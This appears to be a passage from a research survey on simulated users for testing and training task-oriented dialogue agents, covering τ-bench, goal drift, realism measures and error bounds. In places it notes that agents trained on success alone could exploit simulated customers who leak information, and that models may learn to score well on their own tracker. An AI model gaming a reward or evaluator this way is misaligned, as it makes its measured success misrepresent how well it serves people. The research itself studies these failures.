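| Learned, words and behaviour together | 2.64 | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

The simulated user that produced the most convincing dialogues trained one of the weaker systems. A system's success rate with the simulated user it was trained on was also a poor predictor of its success with people. Four systems scored between 96% and 99% with their own simulated user but between 78% and 91% with people. The average success rate across all six simulated users was a better predictor because it identified the two best systems and the worst one.

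Shi and colleagues attributed the weakness of the learned users to how rarely they asked whether anything else was available. People sometimes ask this, and a rule made the agenda-based users ask it often. The learned users mostly kept to the common paths in the recordings, so systems trained on them got little practice in responding to the question. Those systems succeeded in only 20% to 36% of dialogues with agenda-based users, whereas systems trained on agenda-based users succeeded in at least 77% of dialogues with learned ones.

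In the 2018 experiment, by contrast, the agenda-trained policies failed on the other simulator. The two results are compatible if a simulator's variety matters more than how it was made, as the Cambridge and Pittsburgh experiments had suggested a decade earlier. Whether an agenda or a network is more varied can depend on how many rules the agenda has and whether the network samples its replies or has learned only the most common behaviour.

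Simulated users can also be used only to test dialogue systems. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, built one on T5, a pretrained language model. They made weaker versions of a dialogue system, for example by hiding earlier turns from it, and checked whether simulated users ranked the versions as people did. Their simulator's rankings agreed with people's better than those of an agenda-based simulator and an older neural one.

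### A language model with a goal in its prompt

Newer language models can play the user without training on dialogues from the domain. A developer describes the goal in ordinary prose and tells the model to act as the customer. The model writes each message from this prompt and the conversation so far. It has no stack of things still to say, so at every turn it has to infer what it has already mentioned and what remains.

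*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. The agents were language models with software tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings, and GPT-4 played the customers.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The correct outcome is to return the bottle, because that saves $54.04 and the exchange would save $41.64.

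The label is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

For r_action, a program compares the shop's database after the conversation with the database that the correct actions would have produced. The only permitted change is the return of this bottle, with the refund going to a particular credit card. For r_output, the program searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns the bottle but mentions only the first amount scores 1 × 0 = 0.

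The comparison works only if each instruction leads to a single outcome. If an instruction did not specify the payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose differently from one run to the next, and some correct conversations would count as failures. Yao and colleagues therefore revised the instructions after trial runs. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks that agents rarely completed. An agent can still score 1 after breaking a rule if the database does not record the violation, as when it fails to ask the customer to confirm a return.

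In an agenda-based simulator, the same goal determines both the label and what the simulated user says. In τ-bench, the expected database is fixed in advance, but the language model playing the user may not follow its instructions. The table gives invented examples for the water bottle task.

| The simulated customer | The agent | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets to ask for the two amounts | Returns the bottle and mentions only $54.04 | Failure, although it did everything the customer asked |
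| Invents a preference for the exchange | Makes the exchange | Failure, although it followed the customer's wishes |
| Reveals in the first message that perhaps only one request is possible, and which to choose | Returns the bottle and gives both amounts | Success, perhaps only because of the hint |

A simulated user that forgets or invents information makes good conversations fail, and leaking information can let bad ones succeed. These errors may also favour some agents over others. For example, an agent that asks vague questions may draw out more hints than one that asks precise questions, which would raise its score for the wrong reason.

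Errors by the simulated customer also make agents look less consistent. Yao and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but only about 25% in all eight of eight attempts. If the simulated customer ruined 12% of conversations at random, even a flawless agent would succeed in all eight attempts at a task with a probability of only 0.88⁸, or about 36%.

### How often the simulated user drifts from its goal

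The 12% is realistic. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) report an error rate of 40% for the simulated customer in the shop tasks, and a critical error rate of 12%. In new tasks about mobile phones, the rates were 16% and 6%.

They attribute the improvement to giving the simulated customer a simulated phone. When the agent asks the customer to check the status bar, the language model calls a tool that reads the phone's actual state, so it has less opportunity to invent an answer. The label also became more tolerant, because a program checks whether the phone works at the end, for instance whether it has a connection, and does not require a particular sequence of changes. But fixing a phone is a different kind of task from returning goods, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the task from the effect of the tools. Many customers' goals also consist of wishes and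 preferences, which the model cannot look up on a device.

Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, examined about 50 conversations in which two small language models played the user. They sorted the failures into five types:

- Confusing or forgetting parts of the goal accounted for 33%, such as asking to return two items when the goal was to return one and exchange the other.
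- Contradicting the instructions accounted for 23%, such as making up credit card details that the user was not supposed to have.
- Ending the conversation too early or not ending it at all accounted for 21%.
- Running out of turns before raising every request accounted for 12%.
- Getting stuck on one part of the goal, or stopping after it, accounted for 11%.

For a broader test, they split each goal into parts and had another language model track them. The five models they tested failed on roughly 10% to 40% of the parts, depending on the model and the set of goals. On the τ-bench goals, the models completed or attempted at least 94% of their tasks but followed only 37% to 66% of the rules about behaviour, such as revealing little about themselves. These failure rates are not the share of wrong labels, because breaking a rule about politeness doesn't affect the label, though breaking one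 about holding back information may give the agent a success it did not earn.

As a remedy, Mehri and colleagues propose keeping a written record of progress. After every turn, the tracking model updates the status of each part of the goal. A rule counts as followed until the simulated user breaks it, and as broken from then on. A task starts as "incomplete" and can become "complete", or "attempted" if the simulated user did its part but the agent or the shop's system prevented completion.

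The researchers used this record in three stages. First, they showed it to the simulated user before each reply. Next, they had a large model produce 1,000 conversations this way, with its reasoning written out, and trained two smaller models on them to keep track on their own. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward replies that followed the goal. The best improvements over a plain prompt were 5.4 percentage points after the first stage, 11.0 after the second and 14.1 after the third.

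On the shop goals, however, one of the smaller models improved only from 82.0% to 83.2% over all three stages. Showing the record to Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized model, lowered its score by nine points on a set of harder goals. The tracking method produced both the third-stage reward and the final scores, so the models may have learned partly to score well on the tracker. Its statuses matched those of human annotators 86% of the time overall, but only 73% of the time for rules of behaviour, where the simulated users were weakest.

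### The return of the agenda

A record written by a language model can be wrong, and nothing forces the simulated user to follow it. Two projects returned to an explicit agenda and used the language model for a narrower task.

*UserSimCRS v2* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) is a toolkit for testing systems that recommend items such as films. The previous version chose the simulated user's preferences at random as the system asked about them, so a conversation could become incoherent. The new version starts with a target item and a goal made up of constraints and requests, the form Schatzmann and colleagues used in 2007. If the target is Pharrell Williams's song "Happy", the constraints are the genre and the artist, and the request is the year of release. The simulator fills the agenda from this goal and adds dialogue acts when the system asks a question or recommends something.

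A language model turns the system's sentences into dialogue acts and the user's acts into sentences. The component that writes the sentences receives only the current acts, so it cannot reveal the rest of the user's goal. It may still word an act badly, and if the model misreads the system's question, the wrong act can end up on the agenda.

Bernard and Balog do not measure whether this makes the simulated user more reliable, but they show that the choice of simulator can change how recommenders rank. They ran five film recommenders with the agenda-based user and with two users that were only prompted language models. In one set-up, the recommender IAI MovieBot had the lowest satisfaction score of the five with the agenda-based user (1.5 out of 5) and the highest with one of the prompted users (2.5). Without human ratings for the same comparison, we can't tell which simulated user's scores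 were right.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did measure reliability in *ARGUS*. Their agenda holds whole tasks instead of single dialogue acts. At each turn, a language model chooses among four operations on the agenda: PUSH puts a new item on top, POP removes a finished one, MODIFY changes a pending item, and WAIT leaves the agenda unchanged. A program carries out the operations, and a second call to the language model writes the reply.

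In the water-bottle task, the return and the exchange would start on the stack. If the agent asked for a postcode, the model would push an item for answering and pop it afterwards. The customer would not mention the fallback unless the agent explained that only one request was possible. The model would then change the waiting item so that the customer asked for both amounts and chose the larger.

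The researchers scored the simulated users on whether they stayed consistent with the facts, obeyed rules, pursued the goal and used the correct format. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates, so one poor result lowers it sharply. The table compares ARGUS with a plain prompt when Qwen3-235B, the largest of their models, plays the user. MultiWOZ here is a harder, interactive version of the collection that Takanobu and colleagues used.

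| Tasks | Behaviour score, plain prompt | Behaviour score, ARGUS | Agent's success, plain prompt | Agent's success, ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 73.1% | 91.3% | 50.4% | 64.4% |
| Airline | 75.1% | 87.0% | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| MultiWOZ | 88.4% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 67.2% |

The same agent's success rate in the shop tasks rose by 14 percentage points when the simulated customer became more reliable, so a forgetful customer had apparently been causing many of its failures. The fall in the airline tasks is within the margin of error, but a more disciplined customer could lower an agent's success rate by giving away less information.

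The agenda helped most with keeping track of goals and constraints. In the shop tasks, the share of conversations with an unfinished goal fell from 18.5% to 10.6%, and the share in which the simulated user broke a constraint fell from 44.8% to 21.7%. Errors in conditional instructions, such as what to do if only one request is possible, hardly changed (13.7% and 11.7%). The gains also depended on the model. With two smaller versions of Qwen3, ARGUS scored slightly below the plain prompt on MultiWOZ. Mehri and colleagues' method, which tracks the goal in text, scored 63.1% on the shop tasks with the largest model, ten points below the plain prompt.

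ARGUS still breaks constraints in more than a fifth of shop conversations, perhaps because the model that writes the replies sees the whole agenda. Zheng and colleagues included the whole agenda so that the model would take later goals into account. The original agenda passed on only the acts it had just popped, so the rest of the agenda could not leak into a reply.

Zheng and colleagues also counted "illusory successes", in which the agent completes the task but the simulated user has broken at least one rule. These made up 48% to 61% of successes with the other simulated users and 34% with ARGUS. Many of the violations probably made no difference to the outcome, so not all of these successes are wrongly labelled. But some simulated users revealed information early or gave in when the agent struggled. Zheng and colleagues warn that an agent trained on success alone could learn to exploit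 such behaviour. Li and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2016.

The same language model that played the agent also produced the behaviour scores, although the researchers report that these agree closely with their own judgements. ARGUS also has no step that checks the agenda for mistakes. If the program that converts the written goal into tasks leaves one out, the simulated user will pursue the wrong goal.

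### Simulated users trained on what people write

An agenda keeps a language model on task but doesn't make it write like a person. Assistants are trained to give complete, well-organised answers, and they write the same way when they play the user. *Flipping the Dialogue*, which introduced UserLM, found that better assistants are worse at simulating users.

In one experiment in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate on coding and maths problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM replaced earlier simulated users.

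UserLM learned to predict the user's messages, rather than the chatbot's, in real conversations. The lower success rate with UserLM may therefore reflect how GPT-4o performs when people phrase requests carelessly and reveal them bit by bit. But GPT-4o may also have failed because UserLM left out parts of the problem.

Later measurements make this second explanation plausible. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, researchers at Cornell University and Microsoft Research tested simulated users on 2,000 tasks taken from real chatbot conversations. They called a conversation valid if it covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly, contained no gross errors such as copying the instructions, and passed as human on at least one of three automatic detectors.

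| Simulated user | Share of task covered | Looked human to a detector | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| People | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

The prompted assistants also revealed too much of the task too early. Two of them covered 70% to 77% of it in their first message, compared with 56% for people. This is a milder form of the full disclosure that the 2015 success classifier relied on.

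UserLM-2.0 first learns by the same kind of imitation as its predecessor. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for staying on task and for fooling a detector trained to tell its messages from people's. With a fixed detector, the simulated user learned within 75 training steps to write longer messages in fewer turns, which fooled that detector but few others. The researchers therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps, much as Takanobu and colleagues had alternated between training the policy and training the reward.

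The conflict between staying on task and sounding human persisted. The strictest of the three detectors, which was trained separately for each simulated user, gave UserLM-2.0 an average 25.3% probability of being human before reinforcement learning and 9.4% afterwards. The pass rate still rose because a conversation had to pass only one of the three detectors.

Valid conversations are not labelled as successes or failures. The chatbot tasks have no database or expected outcome, so someone would still have to judge whether the assistant had helped. A valid conversation may also omit up to a fifth of the task, and the omitted part could determine whether an answer is right.

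Developers could discard invalid conversations from the training data, but this would favour easy tasks. UserLM-2.0 was tested on equal numbers of tasks with one to seven parts, and it produced valid conversations for 91% of one-part tasks and 13% of seven-part tasks. After filtering, conversations for one-part tasks would make up about 28% of the data and those for seven-part tasks only 4%. A reward model would therefore be trained on few of the long conversations in which a system has the most opportunities to fail.

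## Measuring simulated users against real ones (2024–2026)

A simulated user is realistic if it behaves as people do, predictive if it accurately indicates how well a system will perform with people, and useful for training if systems trained on it serve people better. These qualities do not always go together. In the Cambridge study of 2009, the simulator that trained the better policy was worse at predicting the policy's scores. From 2024 onwards, several groups measured the three qualities separately, often by having people and language models play the same customers.

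### Realism and accuracy as separate aims

Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, gave realism and predictive accuracy separate definitions. A simulated user population U* is realistic if the rule by which it chooses its next act is similar to that of the real users U. It is accurate if a conversational agent CA performs about equally well with both:

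|M(CA, U) − M(CA, U*)| ≤ ε

Here M is a measure of performance, such as the success rate, and ε is the largest error the developer will accept. An older requirement was only that the simulator rank two agents correctly. Suppose two agents succeed with 10% and 20% of people. A simulator that predicts 5% and 80% ranks them correctly, but a developer who trusted it would release an agent that fails most of its users. A developer who saw predictions of 15% and 25% would not make that mistake.

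To test whether simulators that resemble real users also predict the success rate accurately, Bernard and Balog built five simulated populations from recorded dialogues in five domains, including bus timetables and online shopping. Each population in turn stood in for the real users, and they ranked the other four by similarity to it and by error in the predicted success rate. In one comparison, a simulator more similar to the reference on both measures missed the success rate by 80 percentage points, while a less similar one missed it by 20. The two rankings were negatively correlated in six of ten cases.

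The set-up produced some of this disagreement. A formula assigned the success labels using each dialogue's length and last acts, along with the patience and general attitude that the researchers had assigned to each population. With the published weights, the probability of success for two of the five populations never falls below one half, so apparently all their dialogues counted as successes. The experiment therefore shows that realism and accuracy can diverge but gives little evidence of how often they do with people. Bernard and Balog also call similarity the "training objective", although they did not train an agent.

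### People and language models in the same role

Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench, the test of retail and airline agents, with people. They recruited 451 participants online, gave them the customers' instructions for 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of participants covered the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

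For each feature of behaviour, they compared the simulated rate m with the human rate h:

similarity = 100 × 2 · min(m, h) / (m + h)

For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, for a similarity of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, for a similarity of 7. The researchers combined such figures into four scores for behaviour, added one for predicting the agent's success and one for rating the agent as people did, and averaged all six. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, while the best language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

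In one task, a participant had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later was not sure which order the purifier belonged to. The conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the same customer. GPT-4o answered the request in complete sentences, explained that it did not remember the order number, and confirmed the return with thanks. People also became curt when something went wrong, while GPT-4o tended to apologise and suggest something else.

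Such cooperative customers make the agent's work easier. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but it completed more with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. It completed fewer with four models trained specifically to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to these models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, so a simulated user that makes a test harder is not necessarily more realistic.

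A model could also behave unlike people and still predict success well. To measure accuracy, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gaps between the simulated and human success rates:

error = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

where n_b of the N tasks belong to level b. Among the twelve general-purpose models in the main comparison, GPT-4o had the smallest error, 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. Yet its style of communication was the second least human of the twelve. GPT-5.1 reacted to problems most like people but had the largest error, 17.2 points.

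Asking for more realistic behaviour did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its error in predicting success grew from 18 to 29 points.

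### Generous ratings and a noisy reward

After each conversation, participants rated the agent, and language models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, was far more generous than people. On average, it rated the agent 1.11 points higher on a three-step scale of how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-step scale of willingness to use the agent again. But it was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

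The automatic reward in τ-bench was only weakly related to people's judgements of success and quality. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The association between reward and perceived success was 0.168, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

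It is not clear which judgement was wrong. The automatic check accepts only one final state of the database, and later audits found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench. But participants can also overlook mistakes, as callers did in the Cambridge trial of 2011. A participant who doesn't notice that a refund went to the wrong card would rate the conversation a success, and the automatic check would be correct to fail it. Some disagreements arise because the reward leaves out information. An agent that correctly refuses a request forbidden by the shop's rules usually receives a reward of 1, although the customer does not get what they asked for.

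The participants in this study had assigned goals. A language model checked whether each participant had followed the instructions and avoided inventing facts, and only conversations that passed stayed in the data. In a trial on 51 conversations, the check rejected 15, including six that a researcher had accepted. Someone like the caller who forgot to ask for the address of Cote might well have failed it. The 63.6% therefore applies to people who were given goals and mostly remembered them.

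### Which people the simulator predicts

A single success rate for human users can hide large differences between them. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the shop tasks in τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. These goals were also assigned, but the researchers removed hints about identity and behaviour from the instructions.

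An initial test without human participants measured how much the choice of simulated customer mattered. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded in 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and in 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This gap of nearly 9 points is large enough to reverse a comparison of two agents if their developers use different simulated customers.

For the study with people, the researchers ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent. They then chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five, so the average simulated success rate on these 18 tasks was 50%. Participants in the United States reached 45.2%, but the two averages were close only because larger errors cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks that had always failed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on those with a simulated rate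 of 60%. The average error over the six levels was 15.1 percentage points.

Chance explains part of the result for the hardest tasks. If the simulated customer would succeed on a task 20% of the time in the long run, it would still fail five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Some of the tasks in the lowest group were therefore probably easier than their five runs made them appear.

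The table compares participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

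The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The prediction errors are also hard to compare, because each group had only about 40 people with four tasks each, or roughly 27 conversations per level of difficulty. With so few conversations, even a perfect simulator would show an average error of about 7 points.

The evidence for a difference between the American dialects is stronger. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, with about a hundred people or more in each group. The prediction errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. A developer who relied on the simulated customer would have had no warning that the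 agent served one group so much worse than the other.

### When realism corrects the estimate

In conversational search, where people look for information over several turns, greater realism did improve accuracy. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) found that a language model playing a searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 in the human messages. The organisers of a research competition wrote the human messages for its test collection, so the comparison does not include everyday searchers or participants with assigned tasks.

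A one-line instruction to write about 12 words and skip the pleasantries corrected the length of the simulated messages, but their content still differed from that of real ones. People's short messages focused on what they needed to find, which the model's often did not. A classifier trained to detect simulated messages could still separate the two, with an AUC of 0.88 for the default prompt (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). None of the improved prompts brought it much below 0.85. Replacing the prompted model with a small model trained on the human messages lowered the AUC to 0.45.

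Three people also tried to pick out the human in 30 pairs for each model. They were right 28 to 30 times against the prompted model but only 4 to 11 times against the trained model, well below the 15 expected from guessing. They apparently had a consistent idea of how a human searcher writes, and the trained model's messages fitted it better than the human ones did.

The gain in realism mattered most where the search system performed badly. Zerhoudi and colleagues scored the system with nDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when relevant passages appear near the top of the results. On the 2024 test collection, the system scored 0.016 with human messages. The table shows how far each simulated searcher overestimated this score.

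| Simulated searcher | Words per query | Overestimate of nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 28 | 0.136 |
| Prompt asking for short messages | 9 | 0.087 |
| Default queries cut to human length | 11 | 0.071 |
| Model trained on human messages | 12 | 0.014 |

The last overestimate is within the margin of error. The system retrieved nothing relevant for the human messages in 86% of the turns, but in 57% of those turns it retrieved something relevant for the default simulated searcher. A test with that searcher would have hidden most of the system's failures. On an easier collection from 2023, no simulated searcher gave a detectably wrong estimate.

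Realism did not improve the ranking of search systems. AutoSim ranked twelve systems much as the official human assessments did, with correlations of 0.66, 0.91 and 0.91 on three collections. This agreement came from a separate component that judges passage relevance, so it did not depend on how the simulated searcher wrote. A developer could have used the unrealistic searcher to choose between two systems, but not to decide whether either was good enough.

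*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared 154 utterances by people using a visual assistant with more than 63,000 simulated ones. The lengths were similar, but the simulated users spoke much more often. They described what they were about to do in 23.8% of their utterances, compared with 1.3% for people, who mostly carried on in silence. The simulation also exaggerated differences in skill. People's success rate without help rose from 50.0% on their first attempt to 79.3% on their last, while simulated novices reached 25% and simulated experts 100%.

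### How errors can build up over a conversation

A small difference in one reply can change everything that follows. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, proved a limit on how far such differences can distort the return of a policy π:

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max · Σᵢ (H − i) · δᵢ

J_real and J_sim are the average returns with people and with the simulator, H is the maximum number of turns, and R_max is the largest possible size of the reward in one turn. δᵢ measures how much the simulated user's replies in turn i differ from people's, in situations that arise in conversations with people. Each δᵢ is multiplied by the number of turns from i to the end, because a wrong reply can affect the reward in all of them. If δ is the same in every turn, the sum is δ · H(H + 1)/2, which grows with the square of H.

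Suppose 2% of the simulated replies differ from what a person would have said, and each turn earns between 0 and 1 point. Up to 2% of the conversations will have diverged after one turn, up to 4% after two, and so on. Over ten turns, the average return can be wrong by at most 0.02 + 0.04 + … + 0.20 = 1.1 points. Over twenty turns, the limit is 4.2 points, almost four times as much.

This is a worst case. It allows for conversations that never resume their normal course and for errors that all push the return in the same direction. Real conversations often do recover, for instance when the system repeats its question. The proof assumes that a given conversation earns the same reward whether the user is a person or a program, and it does not cover mistakes by a learned reward model.

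The limit on the error grows quadratically when rewards from every turn are added up. If the only reward is a judgement of success at the end, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows in proportion to the number of turns. In the example, the estimated success rate could be wrong by up to 20 percentage points after ten turns and up to 40 after twenty. Wang and colleagues gave a reward only at the end in their experiments, so the linear limit applies there.

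In those experiments, a small model was trained to tutor in maths and to edit documents. The simulated user was either a prompted language model or the same model after further training on dialogues. The maths tutor reached 91.5% accuracy with the further-trained simulator and 89.3% with the prompted one, but the results varied by 1.3 and 3.4 points respectively over three runs, so the difference could be chance. Editing improved clearly, with overlap with the intended text rising from 26.1 to 34.6 on a 100-point scale. However, a larger language model had produced the dialogues used to improve the simulator, and no people tested the results, so the experiments do not show whether a closer match to people caused the improvement.

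### Which simulator trains the better assistant

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did test the results with people. They started from one small language model and trained several assistants from it, changing only the simulated user. Three of the simulated users were prompted to play a person:

- The plain version received a role and an intention, such as having a text rewritten more concisely.
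- Another began with the first message of a real user and improvised the rest.
- The third also received a random personality, such as being impatient.

The researchers trained a fourth simulated user much as UserLM was trained, on people's messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. In all cases, the reward came from two other language models, which scored each conversation with access to the user's intention.

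In the user study, 283 participants chose a writing goal from a list, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult. In each of at least five turns, they picked the better of two assistants' replies. The assistant trained with the plain prompted simulated user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, so participants noticed no improvement from the training. The assistant trained with the WildChat-based simulated user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% interval 54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% with the assistant trained with the plain prompted simulated user (53.4 to 61.1).

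This was not visible in the reward during training. The table shows the assistants' scores out of 100 with two simulated users. One was trained on other WildChat conversations, and none of the assistants had encountered it before. The last column comes from WildBench, a test in which language models use checklists to grade replies to real users' requests.

| Simulated user in training | Score with plain prompted user | Score with new WildChat-based user | Wins against untrained assistant on WildBench |
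|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Plain prompt | 88.5 | 73.0 | 55.4% |
| Real first message | 87.6 | 74.7 | 59.9% |
| Random personality | 87.6 | 76.8 | 61.3% |
| Trained on WildChat | 88.7 | 82.8 | 68.4% |

The four trained assistants look equally good when tested with the plain prompted user, but tests with the unfamiliar user rank them in the same order as WildBench. Shi and colleagues likewise found in 2019 that tests with several simulated users were more informative than tests with the one used in training.

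Replacing the model behind the personality version of the prompted user with newer and larger ones did not significantly improve the trained assistant. But when Suh and colleagues used a larger model for the WildChat-based user, the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one rose from 68.4% to 75.0%.

The participants chose their own goals, so they had more freedom than users in τ-bench, but they judged which reply they preferred rather than whether they had achieved those goals. Each conversation also continued from the preferred reply, so an assistant often had to build on its competitor's replies. This makes it harder to detect an assistant that steers a whole conversation well. On WildBench, the benefit of the WildChat-based user over the plain prompted one was greatest in creative writing and not significant in maths and programming. The benefit may therefore be smaller for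 tasks with a definite outcome, such as finding a restaurant.

Realism predicted usefulness in this study, but choosing a simulator by a general index of realism might have led to the wrong choice. UserLM-8B, which was trained similarly, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below eleven of the twelve general-purpose models in their main comparison. Models trained on chatbot users are bad at following long instructions, which a simulated customer in τ-bench has to do. A simulated user in open conversation needs only a rough intention, and writing the way people do matters more.

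### Training on difficult customers

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained their simulated user on recorded messages and on people's own accounts of why they had sent a message and what they thought of the reply. They identified 13 patterns in these accounts, such as judging by criteria the user has not mentioned or refusing to answer a question. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the simulated user for showing these patterns naturally and at a suitable moment, without contradicting the facts of the task.

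The largest version, with 9 billion parameters, scored 94.0 on a test of how closely its conversations resemble people's. Claude Opus 5, the best of the other models, scored 80.6. Phan and colleagues also ran a GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench and report success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading language models as customers, compared with 63.6% with people as customers. But the figure for people is the same as the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2, so part of the gap may be due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

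The researchers then trained agents with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the simulated user, and tested the agents with nine other simulated users in eight simulated environments, three of which were not used in training. The agents trained with MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with all nine, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10 for those trained with GPT-5.5. Turning the simulated user's private thoughts into advice for the agent during training raised the average to 31.09.

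Phan and colleagues report no test of these agents with people. The agents' success with unfamiliar simulated users is encouraging, because such success matched people's preferences in Suh and colleagues' work, but the nine simulated users could all miss the same aspects of human behaviour. The results also don't show that realism caused the improvement. MIMESIS was also trained to be difficult in 13 ways, and variety alone can improve training, as it did with the random simulated student at Pittsburgh in 2007.

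### Users with goals of their own

The τ-bench comparisons measure how people pursue a goal they have just read. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) gave participants a little more freedom by rewriting the tasks of τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, to leave out directions such as being mysterious and revealing little. The rewritten tasks kept every aim and condition on which success depends. Participants could hesitate and phrase things in their own way, but they still knew before their first message what would count as success.

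WildChat contains conversations in which people wanted something for themselves. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) selected points in these conversations where the user had stated an opinion and the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed it, then compared the user's actual next message with one that GPT-6 Luna wrote from the same conversation. Among people who replied, 20.5% objected after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Luna objected 27.1% of the time in both cases.

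Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right, as judged by another language model.

| Assistant's reaction to the user's opinion | Assistant's position | People who objected | Luna objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge | Incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement | Correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement | Incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The user then repeated the argument, whereas Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. When Luna plays the user, a lack of objections is better evidence that the assistant is right than it would be with a real person.

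Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as people did, but they objected to 43% and 50% of the challenges, respectively, compared with about 21% for people. A simulator can thus reproduce how a reaction changes with the situation while getting its overall frequency wrong. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models assigned all the labels in the study and the challenges were unusually explicit. The records also do not show whether any of these users got what they wanted.

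*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations in which it was possible to verify whether the customer bought anything. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. The simulation was least accurate for customers who decided not to buy, so an agent trained on simulated customers would get little practice with people who are about to leave. A purchase is an objective label and requires no assigned goal, but it records the seller's success. A customer who leaves after learning that the product is unsuitable may have been served well but would still count as a failure.

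*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulated and real users on eight dimensions: intent, feedback, emotion, identity, knowledge, message length, language and errors. Like other measures of realism, these do not show whether the real users succeeded, even if a simulated user matches them on every dimension.

Goals that change during a conversation are harder still. One of the 13 patterns in MIMESIS is a user who gradually raises the requirements, a pattern based on people's reports of their own conversations. But the simulated user was trained on it in customer-service scenarios with fixed records and rules, and its reward measured how convincingly it behaved, not whether the agent kept up with the new requirements.

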